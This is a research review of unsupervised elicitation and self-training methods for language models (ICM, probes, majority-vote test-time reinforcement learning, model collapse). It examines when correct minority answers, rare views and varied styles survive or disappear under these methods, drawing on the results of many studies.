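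The benchmark may have been in Llama's training text, which Wen and colleagues could not inspect. They note that they changed the format of the questions, and argue that a model that had memorised the answers should have scored above 60% at the start. The second argument is weak because a model can score low at the start if it hasn't understood the task, even if it has memorised the answers. Shrivastava and colleagues found that a stray space at the end of the prompt may have lowered the model's scores, and that adding four examples with *random* labels raised accuracy on TruthfulQA by about 13 percentage points.

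### Are the misconceptions really the majority view?

Even a perfect score would be evidence against majority-following only if the misconceptions were the majority view in the training corpus. *HalluLens* (2025), a later benchmark paper, says that they appear frequently in training data but gives no count. The indirect evidence is mixed. In 2021 the larger models were less truthful, as one would expect if they were better at imitating a corpus full of misconceptions. Lin and colleagues also considered that their questions might exploit weaknesses of large models unrelated to imitation. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, a 2025 update from the benchmark's creators, reports that larger models now seem to do better even before post-training, though with less confidence for free-form answers.

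A myth can also be common in the corpus without being the majority view there, because writers often repeat a myth to refute it. Many texts may mention watermelons growing in the stomach, while most writers who explicitly judge the claim say it is false. ICM's prompt ends with "I think this Claim is", so the model has to complete it with such a judgement. ICM's answers may therefore have matched the majority view in the relevant text on many of these questions.

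The model's confidence supports the same conclusion. Shrivastava and colleagues found that the untrained model's most confident quarter of TruthfulQA labels were much more accurate than its average label. If the pretrained prior strongly favoured the misconceptions, its confident labels should have been among its least accurate. The prior therefore probably already favours many of the true answers, so they are not rare correct beliefs in the strict sense. TruthfulQA is good evidence that ICM doesn't simply repeat well-known myths, but much weaker evidence that ICM can overturn a false answer that the prior favours.

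### Simpler methods do nearly as well

Shrivastava and colleagues also tested which parts of ICM make it work. They measured how far each simpler method closed the accuracy gap between an untrained model and one given true labels. For example, if true labels raise accuracy from 60% to 90%, a method that closes 80% of the gap reaches 84%.

Putting two examples with random labels in the prompt recovered 53% to 93% of the gap, depending on the dataset. Random labels contain no information about the right answers, so the examples must have helped by showing the model what kind of task it was. Bootstrapping combined with a consistency rule recovered 83% to 100%, and fine-tuning on the resulting labels recovered 91% to 99%. The TruthfulQA figures used the same leaky rule as ICM. None of these methods directly searches for labels that predict each other, although bootstrapping may favour such labels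 indirectly.

The researchers also had trouble reproducing ICM itself, even after confirming their settings with Wen and colleagues. On the chatbot responses, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75%, then fell to 46% before ICM had labelled all 256 examples. On the blog posts, accuracy peaked at about 65% and then fell to 60%. A developer without true labels would not know when to stop ICM to avoid these drops.

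When the training set grew from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000, scores rose by roughly 10 percentage points with true labels, but the simpler self-labelling methods mostly gained nothing or fell to between 50% and 55%. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that the larger training runs with true labels taught the model something new, which its own labels could not do. Wen and colleagues saw a similar limit when they trained Claude models to judge chatbot responses. On two of the hardest test sets, most of the judges were close to chance, but one trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%.

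Much of the success on these benchmarks thus seems to come from making the task clear to a model that already knows many of the answers. This is useful, but it works only if the model picks up on truth rather than some other distinction.

### When something is more salient than truth

Canavan and colleagues tested what happens when it isn't. They tried prompting methods, including bootstrapping, and linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Some probes learned without labels, while others learned from labels on a much easier task. They did not fine-tune any models or run ICM, so the study is only indirect evidence about models fine-tuned on ICM's labels. Most of the tests used Llama 3.1 8B, which is small and old by 2026 standards.

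One dataset contains political statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact, with separate, uncorrelated labels for factual correctness and political leaning. The methods' answers matched political leaning when the prompt was about whether a statement leaned left, but nearly every method Canavan and colleagues tried still gave answers that matched political leaning better than factual correctness when the prompt was about whether the statement was factually correct. The only exceptions were ensembles that combined many probes, each following a different direction of variation in the model's activity. With a prompt about whether online comments were sexually explicit, the answers from every method except bootstrapping matched toxicity about as closely as sexual explicitness, or more closely.

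Labels that follow political leaning are a serious problem for rare correct beliefs. A true statement that comes mostly from one side gets the same label as that side's false statements, and the labels still look consistent with each other.

The researchers also created the problem artificially. They gave the model one correct and one incorrect solution to each maths problem, and added a line saying that a professor thought the answer was a particular number. The number came from one of the two solutions, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points, compared with less than 5 for unusual punctuation in one of the solutions and less than 2 for a change of tense. A professor's opinion is reasonable evidence outside an experiment, but these methods gave it enough weight to override maths that they could often judge correctly without it.

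### When the exceptions are rare

Canavan and colleagues also varied how often the unusual class appeared in the unlabelled training examples. In one task, methods had to detect malicious sequences of computer commands after training on examples that were 50%, 99% or 100% safe. They scored each method by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, where 0.5 is chance. With 99% or 100% safe examples, no method that used the examples scored above 0.75. Results were already poor with balanced data, partly because the methods picked up on features such as length, and often got worse as malicious examples became rarer.

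A probe trained on labelled comparisons of numbers, such as which of two is larger, used none of the command examples. It scored 0.87 with Llama 70B but only 0.67 with the 8B model. A little outside supervision can therefore help even when it is on a different subject, but this depends on the model.

In maths, two kinds of unsupervised probe did much worse when all the training solutions were correct, as the researchers expected. Surprisingly, when all the solutions were *wrong*, the same probes did as well as with balanced data, or better. So a shortage of one class doesn't always make a probe worse. These experiments also concern rare kinds of example, which aren't necessarily rare beliefs. They are most relevant to a developer who trains on mostly ordinary questions and hopes the model will also learn to spot the few with surprising answers.

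### Confidence about politics

Canavan and colleagues ran their mixed test of maths solutions and contested political claims on Llama 70B. To check whether the political claims got the middling scores they should, they defined a measure of relative confidence:

$$\text{relative confidence} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{Var}(G)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)}$$

Here $G$ is the set of truth scores on maths and $X$ is an equal mixture of maths and political scores. The measure is 50% if the maths and political scores have the same distribution. It approaches 100% if the method spreads its maths scores from clearly false to clearly true and scores every political claim near the middle.

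Every method without labels for the task scored below 60%, including some that were good at maths. If the political and maths scores have the same average, this means the variance of the political scores was at least two thirds that of the maths scores. Some methods instead scored low because they learned to separate maths from politics rather than true from false.

Bootstrapping classified all the politically liberal answers as correct, according to *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a summary of the same work. This failure bears directly on minority value positions because the method treated a contested question of values as a factual question with one right side. The liberal tilt is consistent with the surplus of left-leaning documents that Ceron and colleagues found in other models' training data, though nobody has shown that such a surplus caused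 it. A probe trained with labels, including a neutral score for political claims, performed well. The model's internal activity therefore contains the distinction between facts and contested values, but the unsupervised methods didn't find it.

### Salience and frequency

The experiments suggest that a model can recover a rarely stated truth when it knows that truth and readily sorts answers by whether they are true. How often the corpus states the answer matters less, though a model can't recover an answer it never learned and can't infer. On the PolitiFact statements, political leaning was easier to pick up than truth.

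Models trained from scratch give some direct evidence that frequency alone doesn't determine which answer a model prefers. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models on 5,000 maths problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only reproduced these frequencies would give the correct solution a 50% probability. With random errors, the largest model in this experiment, at 86 million parameters, gave it 59%, counting every error that could have occurred. When the wrong solutions all followed one consistent false rule, the share was about 49%, so the preference for the truth disappeared. However, smaller models showed no such preference even with random errors, and the truth was still preferred to one other false rule, 56% to 44%.

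Another reason to think TruthfulQA is an easy test is that its myths have little to do with each other. Believing a myth about watermelon seeds, for example, doesn't make one about the colour of blood more likely, so coherence doesn't give these myths the advantage it gives a set of connected views.

Salience also differs between moral questions. Alizadeh and colleagues found that ICM raised Llama 8B's accuracy from 65% to 86% on everyday moral judgements, but only from 52% to 60% on comparisons of how pleasant two situations are. Both scores measure agreement with annotator consensus.

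There is some risk of circularity, because it is easy to call a concept salient after a method has found it. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, offer a more independent test. They gave the model a prompt with correctly labelled claims that were either obviously true or obviously false, such as the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. The labels fit the rules "say what is true" and "say what sounds true" equally well. They then tested the model on 287 surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year, and on 277 common misconceptions.

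When tested at different points in pretraining, the open model OLMo 3 switched back and forth between the two rules, sometimes suddenly. In a related test, the model had to solve sums even though the earlier answers in the prompt happened to count upwards. The 32-billion-parameter version got 81% right after 2.17 trillion words and word fragments of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion, and 82% after 2.21 trillion. Larger models chose the deeper rule more often, but not reliably.

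The training text was in random order throughout, so the frequency of any claim hardly changed between these versions. A developer therefore can't predict whether self-training will recover a truth by counting how often the corpus states it. A better guide would be to test the exact version of the model that is about to train on its own labels, using a small set of questions whose correct answers are known but surprising.

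## Majority voting as a training signal when the correct answer is rare

When self-training rewards the most common of a model's own answers, whether it reinforces a rare correct answer depends mainly on how often the model gives that answer, and the odds are easy to calculate. The standard example is test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), by Zuo and colleagues, which trains the model on the test questions themselves, without their solutions.

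### One update

Suppose a model answers a maths problem correctly 30% of the time, gives one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, and gives other wrong answers the remaining 20%. The 64 responses that TTRL samples would typically include 32 with the popular wrong answer, 19 with the correct one and 13 with other answers, so the majority vote would make the popular wrong answer the label.

To save computation, TTRL then trains on only 32 of the 64 responses. About 16 of them match the label and get a reward of 1. The other 16, including nine or ten correct ones, get 0. The training algorithm subtracts the group's average reward (0.5) and divides by the standard deviation (also 0.5), so every response with the popular wrong answer gets +1 and every other response gets -1. The update makes responses with +1 more likely and those with -1 less likely, and it penalises a correct solution as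 much as nonsense. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises the vote for discarding every minority response regardless of quality.

Suppose the update multiplies the winning answer's probability by 1.2 before rescaling. If the wrong answer wins, it rises from 50% to 54.5% and the correct one falls from 30% to 27.3%. The next vote uses the updated model, so the correct answer starts further behind.

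### More votes can make the error more certain

The table shows how often the correct answer gets more votes than its main rival, leaving out ties.

| Responses sampled | Correct 30%, rival 50% | Correct 40%, rival 35% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 40% |
| 16 | 14% | 53% |
| 64 | 3% | 65% |
| 256 | 0.01% | 81% |

In the first case, the correct answer can win a vote only through sampling luck, and a larger sample makes that less likely. It wins about one vote in seven with 16 responses and about one in thirty with 64. A single win would not be enough, because at a factor of 1.2 per update the correct answer needs three more wins than its rival to catch up.

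In the second case, more sampling helps, but a narrow lead is easily lost. When each majority vote uses 64 responses, the rival answer still wins about 30% of the time, and a single win would put it ahead, 39% to 37%.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate these two sources of error. The model's most common answer may be wrong, or the sample may fail to show which answer is most common. For questions with two possible answers, they prove that the chance of the second error is at most $e^{-2m(\rho - 1/2)^2}$, where $m$ is the number of responses and $\rho$ is the share that are correct. Sampling more responses quickly reduces the chance of the second error but does not reduce the first. Their training method only tries to limit the damage from unlucky samples. They argue that, without outside information,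 a decisive wrong majority generally can't be distinguished from a decisive right one.

### The jury theorem

The usual argument for majority voting is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that the members of a jury choose between two options, vote independently, and are each right with the same probability $p$ above one half. The majority is then more likely to be right than any single member, and its chance of being right approaches 1 as the jury grows (McCoy and Prelec, 2017, *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions*). By the same reasoning, if $p$ is below one half, the majority of a large jury is almost certainly wrong.

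A language model's responses to one question are independent only in the sense that each is a separate random draw. They all share the model's misconceptions. Suppose a model gets yes-or-no questions right 60% of the time. If this holds for every question, a majority vote of 101 responses is right 98% of the time. But the model might instead be right 90% of the time on three fifths of the questions and 15% of the time on the rest, which also averages 60%. The vote is then right on almost all of the first group and almost none of the second, so its accuracy is still about 60%.

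### Why training works despite wrong labels

In view of this, the results of TTRL are surprisingly good. Zuo and colleagues raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in maths, from 12.9% to 40.2% on a set of problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. At the start, majority voting gave the right label for only 37% of these problems. On another test set, a version of the model with 1.5 billion parameters ended with an average accuracy more than 20 points above that of its *original* majority vote, so it had not simply adopted its initial majority answers. (The larger model dropped slightly, from 29.1% to 27.7%, on graduate-level science questions.)

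Part of their explanation is the "lucky hit", in which a wrong response gets the correct reward, 0, because it differs from the wrong label. On the AIME problems, the model's most common answer made up only 16.6% of its responses, so most wrong responses differed from the label, and 92% of the rewards were correct.

That percentage overstates how well the method works. If a model is right about 13% of the time, giving every response a 0 would be about 87% accurate and would teach it nothing. Lucky hits also depend on the wrong answers differing from one another. In the example with the 50% rival, only the 20% of responses with various other answers get the correct reward. If the label on a yes-or-no question is wrong, every reward is wrong.

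Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) offer a better explanation in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. Each update combines many questions and changes parameters that all of them share. They found that, at ordinary batch sizes, a question's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's response to it. If wrong labels push the model in unrelated directions, their effects mostly cancel out, while the effects of correct labels add up because they push in a common direction.

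To test this, they reversed some of the correct rewards and compared the resulting updates with the original update using a cosine, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. Reversing 20% of the rewards at random left the cosine at about 1. Reversing the same share for only the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones lowered it to 0.29. Reversing 31% by the same rule made the update point slightly the wrong way. They found that real majority-vote errors in maths behaved like the random reversals, but they expect the method to fail on widely shared misconceptions, where errors have a common direction.

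### Questions with a wrong majority

Wilson and colleagues also tested 134 hard maths problems outside the training set. The original model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of them. After 20 updates on other problems, the majority answer was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. Only 4.4% of the majority answers that had been correct became wrong. Majority-vote training can therefore recover a minority answer, provided that what the model learns from other problems supports it.

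But it recovered far fewer than training on correct labels did. The gains below are in percentage points and cover all 500 test problems.

| Training signal | Accuracy of a single response | Accuracy of the majority of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | +23.7 | +2.6 |
| Correct labels | +26.2 | +9.9 |

Voting gave about 90% of the improvement in single responses but only about a quarter of that in majority answers. The model mostly became more reliable at giving answers it already favoured.

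The results look worse for problems the model trains on repeatedly. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, followed individual problems through TTRL with three small models. They classed 0.7% of problems as learned, meaning the model went from failing to solving them, and 21.6% as degraded, meaning the model could solve them at first but later became less accurate on them.

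This comparison probably exaggerates the harm because it counts only complete successes as gains but any substantial drop in accuracy as a loss. With Llama 3.2 3B, 53.8% of the problems in one test set counted as degraded, yet average accuracy on that set rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, which is unlikely if accuracy fell sharply on more than half of the problems. The harm also varied greatly between models, and only 0.8% of the same problems were degraded for the strongest of the three.

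Lin and colleagues looked at the problems on which Llama ended up degraded or always wrong. Early in training, the correct answer won about 58% of the votes on these problems, but by the final third it won almost none. While the winning answer was still changing often from one step to the next, 41.1% of responses were correct, compared with only 3.3% after the winner settled. Many of these correct answers therefore became rare only during training, which can happen when the correct answer has a narrow lead and a few early votes go wrong.

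He et al. used majority rewards to train a model on 32 problems chosen because the majority answer was almost always wrong. After 100 steps, none of the majority labels was correct, and the model's answers agreed with each other more. Yet its accuracy improved on two other sets of competition problems. A model can therefore lose the correct answer to one question and improve in general ability during the same run.

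### Later collapse

Longer training on more data can damage the model more widely. He et al. trained a small model on about 17,000 problems, and at first rewarding the majority answer worked as well as or better than training with correct labels. Then the model's answers kept getting more consistent while its accuracy fell. Even the most stable settings they found only delayed the collapse to around 1,000 steps. When they used 128 problems or fewer, training stayed stable for the 600 steps they ran. They suggest that a small set makes the model memorise particular answers without changing how it reasons in general.

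*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) proposed a similar training loop, which requires the vote to be more accurate than a single response in every round. This can stop being true as the model changes. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), every model except one specialised in maths failed under prolonged training with this kind of reward.

*Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that models trained by majority vote did about as well on other tasks after collapsing on maths as they had before. This is likely because the models had learned to write the same wrong final answer every time, which earns the full reward, while their reasoning stayed largely intact.

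### Changing the vote

Lin and colleagues try to preserve minority answers for longer by giving a small reward to any losing answer with at least a quarter of the votes, as long as the winner keeps changing. In the opening example, the correct answer would reach that threshold in about 84% of voting rounds. But a rival that leads 50% to 30% wins nearly every round, so the winner would rarely change and the reward might never take effect. An answer with a 10% share would almost never reach the threshold.

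On its own, this rule raised average accuracy over four test sets from 24.1% to 27.6% for Llama and from 42.3% to 44.1% for Qwen2.5-7B. The rule can't distinguish correct minority answers from wrong ones, so these gains don't show how many correct minority answers it kept.

The method in *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority label only when the consensus is strong, and uses negative labels to rule out unlikely answers. This should help with close votes, but a strong consensus can still be wrong. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks responses with a tool, and this outside evidence can overturn a false answer that would otherwise gain votes in every round. This is the most promising of the three approaches when the correct answer is rare, but it works only where a tool can check the answer.

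Counting identical answers doesn't work for open-ended questions, because two responses rarely use the same words. In *Semantic Voting*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead group responses by meaning, keep only the largest group, and train the model to prefer the response closest to the rest of that group over the one furthest from it. They tested this on translation and summarisation, where an outlier is often a bad response. On a moral question, the discarded groups could be the minority positions, which the method would never train on, though it would not penalise them directly.

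None of these experiments trained a model on contested values, but majority voting would probably favour whichever view the model already expresses more often. If a model takes one side of a question 60% of the time and the other side 40%, the less common side wins only about 4% of votes with 64 responses. A two-sided question also has few scattered answers to produce lucky hits. If the model leans the same way on many political questions, the updates would share a direction and add up, whereas unrelated errors in maths would cancel.

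### Different models, same mistakes

Polling several models might give more independent votes than polling one. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested five open-weight models with 4 to 235 billion parameters on yes-or-no and true-or-false questions. They took 25 responses from each model and also pooled all 125. They did not train the models, so the study measures the quality of the votes, not the effect of training on them.

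Voting did not consistently improve on single responses. On factual questions, it raised one model's accuracy from 74.0% to 79.9% and left three of the other four almost unchanged. On a test of common sense, three of the four models lost about 23 points. These drops are so similar that a fault in how the researchers extracted the answers may have contributed. On 100 questions about events after the models' training data ended, no way of combining the answers did better than chance.

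The pooled models answered only 5.7% of 35 questions from *Humanity's Last Exam* correctly, where guessing would give 50%. A low score was likely because the benchmark consists of questions that leading models had failed. But most of the pooled models were not used to select those questions, so the result suggests that different models share mistakes.

The same paper gives stronger evidence of shared mistakes in mathematics. When several models got a question wrong in a standard set of maths problems, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. A single model's most common wrong answer made up 65% to 87% of its wrong responses on that set, compared with 20% to 63% on the harder AIME problems. Lucky hits should therefore be more common on AIME, where Zuo and colleagues observed them.

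Denisov-Blanch and colleagues then showed models 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D, though no answer was correct. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, some pairs of models reached 0.35. If all four letters were equally common, that would mean choosing the same letter about 51% of the time instead of 25%. The scale already corrects for models favoring the same letter, so these pairs must have been responding to the strings in similar ways. Shared factual beliefs can't explain this agreement, but the experiment doesn't show how much such tendencies affect answers to real questions.

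### Surprisingly popular answers

One way to recover a correct answer that most people reject is to ask each person for an answer and a prediction of how everyone else will answer, then pick the answer that is more popular than predicted.

The usual example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The correct answer is no, because the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose 80% of people say yes and expect 95% to agree with them. The other 20% say no, but they know the mistake is common, so they expect 80% to say yes. On average, people predict that 92% will say yes and 8% will say no. The method chooses "no" because 20% of people gave that answer, which is more than predicted.

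This works because people who know the answer also have some idea that others don't. Prelec and McCoy proved that the method finds the best answer to a two-option question if there are enough respondents and they reason as ideal Bayesians. McCoy and Prelec later built a statistical model on the same idea, and it performed well on data from seven studies of people, with tasks ranging from estimating art prices to diagnosing skin lesions.

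With language models the method failed to find the truth reliably. In the single-model tests by Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, its accuracy was never more than about six points above or below that of an ordinary majority vote. With the pooled models on *Humanity's Last Exam*, choosing the *opposite* of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80% of the time. (An appendix to the paper says that the method brought large gains on those questions, but the reported results contradict this.)

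A likely reason is that repeated responses from one model don't include a separate group of experts. A "Harrisburg" response comes from the same model as the "Philadelphia" responses, and isn't based on separate knowledge of why the others are wrong. Pooling different models could in principle supply such experts, but these models rarely both gave the right answer and predicted that the others would miss it. They were much better at predicting what other models would say than at judging what was true. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues suggest using such predictions to flag questions on which models may share a mistake, so that a person or a tool can check the answer.

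## Repeated self-training: which kinds of variety disappear

Repeated self-training can change the style of a model's answers as well as their content. In the most direct experiment, Qiu and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, 12 scientific questions, such as how photosynthesis works, and 4 emotional ones, including one from someone who had just lost a job. In each of 2,048 rounds, the model answered every question again, and each prompt included its current answers to the other questions.

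The scientific answers gradually took on the style of the emotional ones, which hardly changed, even though only a quarter of the questions had started with that style. Eventually the answers about photosynthesis included phrases like "a sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming".

This agrees with the theory that coherence optimization can favor a minority, but it doesn't explain why the emotional style won. Perhaps a warm tone is acceptable in an answer about photosynthesis, while a textbook tone is very unsuitable in a reply to someone who has lost a job. The emotional style would then be the only one that fits all 16 questions.

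Qiu and colleagues call the setup lightly cherry-picked. They tried two other setups, and the results pointed in the same direction but were less consistent. The test also measured only style, not correctness.

### Anchoring the answers to the start

Qiu and colleagues also ran coherence optimization on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, using the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. Each run had 100 problems and 40 rounds. In every round, a random quarter of the current solutions served as worked examples in the prompt, and the model solved the remaining problems again. Over 100 runs, average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6%. The gain was smaller when more solutions stayed fixed in each round, with accuracy reaching only 27.7% when 85% were fixed.

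In a separate set of runs, accuracy on 200 problems that never appeared in the prompts rose from about 30% to 38–40%. Meta reports 44.4% for the same model with different prompting, so much of the gain may have come from bringing out an ability the model already had.

In some preliminary runs, the solutions converged on a narrow range (mode collapse). Qiu and colleagues suspect that the search had found solutions that fitted together well but were often wrong. To counter this, they drew each new solution from an equal mixture of the model with the current examples in its prompt and the model with its starting prompt. They report that this reduced mode collapse and made progress steadier, but they don't say by how much.

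This anchor also sets a minimum chance of selection for minority answers. If an answer has a 20% share with the starting prompt, it has at least a 10% chance of selection in every later round, however much the other answers change. If the method also squares the probabilities, the 20% share becomes 6% and the minimum becomes 3%. But each finished set contains only one answer per question, so an answer with a 3% chance will usually be missing.

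### How a rare view vanishes

These experiments changed only the answers in the model's prompt, not the model. Training each new model on the last one's output can also reduce variety. Suppose 1% of a model's answers to a question express a certain view. A sample of 200 answers will contain no example of that view about 13% of the time. If the next model learns how common the view is only from a sample with no examples, the view's share drops to zero and stays there unless new data reintroduce it.

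The view can also appear more often than expected by chance. In this simple model, these gains and losses balance out on average, so the view's average share over many runs stays at 1%. But a view that reaches zero can't recover, so the chance that it has disappeared keeps growing, from just over one half after five rounds to about 70% after ten. In the runs where the view survives ten rounds, its average share is more than 3%.

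Larger samples make such accidents much less likely. With 2,000 answers, the chance of missing the view in the first round is about two in a billion. A language model also never gives a sentence a probability of exactly zero, and it may be able to reconstruct a missing view from related ones. Chance therefore mainly threatens views so rare that a sample contains only a handful of examples. Sharpening can remove a view much faster. Squaring the probabilities cuts a 1% share to 0.01%, and a sample of 200 will then miss the view 98% of the time.

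*Losing our Tail, Again* (Vanmassenhove, 2025) describes earlier experiments in which machine translation systems usually translated the English word "president" as the masculine *président* and rarely as the feminine *présidente*. Under repeated training, the rare feminine plural *présidentes* disappeared completely, although it is the standard word for a group of women presidents.

### The debate about model collapse

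Researchers call the general problem model collapse. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* that indiscriminate training on model-generated data makes the rare material in the tails of the original distribution disappear. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year that developers can avoid collapse by keeping the real data and adding synthetic data to it. *Technohybridism* (2026) summarises both results.

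The two results are compatible, and later work supports both. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) reports proofs that variance inevitably shrinks towards zero when synthetic data replace all the training data in every round. Researchers still disagree mainly about how closely this setup resembles real training. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) cites Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues, who argued in 2025 that the severity of collapse depends on strong assumptions and that more realistic training may weaken the effect.

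Keeping the old data helps because each new batch makes up a smaller part of the total. Suppose a collection starts with 200 answers, two of which express the rare view, and each round adds 200 answers from the latest model. After nine rounds, the standard deviation of the view's share is about 0.5 percentage points, compared with about 2.1 if each batch replaced the previous one. The two original answers also stay in the collection, so the view's share can't reach zero.

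This protects the view from chance losses, but much less from a steady push towards the most likely answer. The table tracks a view that starts with a 20% share, assuming that every model exactly reproduces the shares in its training data. In the last three rows, the model's output is sharper than its training data because the method squares the probabilities.

| Training data in each round | Average share after 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 5 rounds |
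|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered output only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Sharpened output only | 5.9% | 0.4% | almost 0% |
| All earlier data plus sharpened output | 12.9% | 9.4% | 5.0% |
| Half fresh human data, half sharpened output | 12.9% | 11.1% | 10.7% |

Keeping all the data only slows the decline, because the original answers become a shrinking part of the collection. Adding a constant proportion of fresh human data in each round stops the decline, in this case at roughly half the original share.

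Even with fresh data in every round, counting the images in a category can miss a loss of variety within it. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, trained image generators on mixtures of fresh real examples and the previous generator's output, and added random noise to some of that output. In their test on pictures of clothing and accessories, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags after six rounds, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The noise had pushed images of other items just far enough to be classified as bags, while making typical bags less typical.

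These were small image generators, and self-training on text doesn't normally involve adding noise on purpose. Still, a count of political answers could be misleading in a similar way, because a model might take the minority side as often as before but stop giving the arguments that side's supporters make.

### Surface markers and deeper syntax

Whether a feature of language disappears depends on more than its rarity. *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language* (Liu, 2026) tracked 17 features of English in five small models, with 124 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Each model wrote 3,000 texts, trained on them, and repeated the process through 11 generations, including the original model. The self-training used no human text and did not select for better outputs.

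Before the experiment, Liu gave every feature a depth from 0 to 3, according to how many nested grammatical relations it requires. Words like "however" and "perhaps" have depth 0, questions and passives have depth 2, and the subjunctive has depth 3. In GPT-2, the smallest model, linking words such as "however" more than doubled, and hedges such as "perhaps" rose by 44%. Question marks fell by 92% and passives by 56%.

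The table gives the average change in frequency between the first and last generations for four of the models.

| Model | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | +25% | -10% | -47% | -53% |
| Pythia (410 million) | +252% | +79% | +25% | -71% |
| Pythia (1.4 billion) | +200% | +50% | +131% | -44% |
| Pythia (2.8 billion) | +345% | +51% | -3% | +4% |

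In the largest model, the deeper features stayed near their original frequency while surface markers multiplied, so Liu's claim that deep syntax "dies" is too strong for that model. There are also large exceptions. Exclamation marks have depth 0 but fell by 99% in GPT-2, and parentheses have depth 2 but rose by 723% in the Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters. The subjunctive is the only feature at depth 3.

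Across all five models, a feature's rate of decline correlated more strongly with its depth (rank correlation 0.54) than with its original frequency (0.23). For GPT-2 alone, the correlation with depth was 0.37, which could easily be chance. In a control that trained on human text instead, the correlation with depth was 0.04, so the pattern seems to come from training on the models' own output, not from repeated training in general.

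GPT-2's texts also became much more predictable to GPT-2 itself. Their perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, fell from 41.2 to 13.1. At the same time, common measures of complexity improved, as the texts used a wider range of words and their sentences had deeper grammatical trees. A developer who relied on these summary measures would have missed the loss of questions and passives.

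None of the 17 features is an opinion, so the study provides only indirect evidence about minority views. It suggests that a view's survival may depend on how hard it is to express. A position that requires a conditional argument might become less common than one that fits in a slogan, even if both started out equally common, but Liu did not test this.

### Male nurses and female professors

Self-training can also affect how well a model handles people who don't fit the usual pattern. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 27,752 human-written biographies of people in 28 professions, then for five rounds on biographies it had generated.

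After each round, the model read real biographies and chose each person's profession from two similar options, such as nurse and physician. For every profession, the researchers compared the model's accuracy on men and women. Their gap score is the average of the squared differences, so a score of zero means the model was equally accurate on both in every profession.

They generated the biographies in two ways. In one, the model continued the opening of a real biography, so only about half of the text was synthetic. In the other, it wrote a whole biography after seeing three real examples. They also compared continuing to train the same model from round to round with restarting each round from the same earlier model. The last column of the table shows accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing would score 25%.

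| Training method | Highest gap score | Gap score after 5 rounds | MMLU after 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-training | – | 13.2 | 42.1% |
| Same model, real openings | 20.4 | 19.4 | 32.1% |
| Same model, real examples | 18.8 | 13.5 | 24.6% |
| Restarted model, real openings | 18.3 | 17.9 | 39.1% |
| Restarted model, real examples | 19.7 | 18.9 | 37.3% |

With real openings and no restart, the model became relatively better at recognising female nurses and male professors, which put male nurses and female professors at a growing disadvantage. This harm resembles the effect of shrinkage on unusual cases.

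The scores are noisy. With a restarted model and real openings, for example, the gap fell from 17.4 to 14.2 in one round and rose to 18.3 in the next. But the gap was above its starting value in all 20 measurements after self-training began. In the one case where it almost returned to that value, the model's general knowledge score had fallen to the level of guessing, so the smaller gap doesn't indicate a real recovery.

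The results of Proskurina and colleagues only partly support their conclusion that bias grows before general ability deteriorates. With the same model and real openings, the gap rose in the first round while MMLU accuracy barely moved. But the largest jump came in the fourth round, after accuracy had fallen from 42% to below 36%.

No comparable experiment seems to have tracked political positions over several rounds of self-training. Gender stereotypes about jobs are only a partial substitute, because they concern a model's expectations about people, whereas a model may endorse or reject a political position.

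### Correct but unusual solutions

A model's output can become less varied even when training selects only correct answers. In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) had three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters write 50 answers to each question, then checked the answers against the known solutions. They trained the models on the correct answers, on pairs of correct and incorrect answers, or on each in turn. Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 61.8% to between 68.9% and 72.8%, depending on the method.

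Over the same rounds, Mistral's answers became more alike in wording and meaning, and its maths solutions used more similar equations. Both correct and incorrect answers became less varied, so the model was losing valid alternatives along with mistakes.

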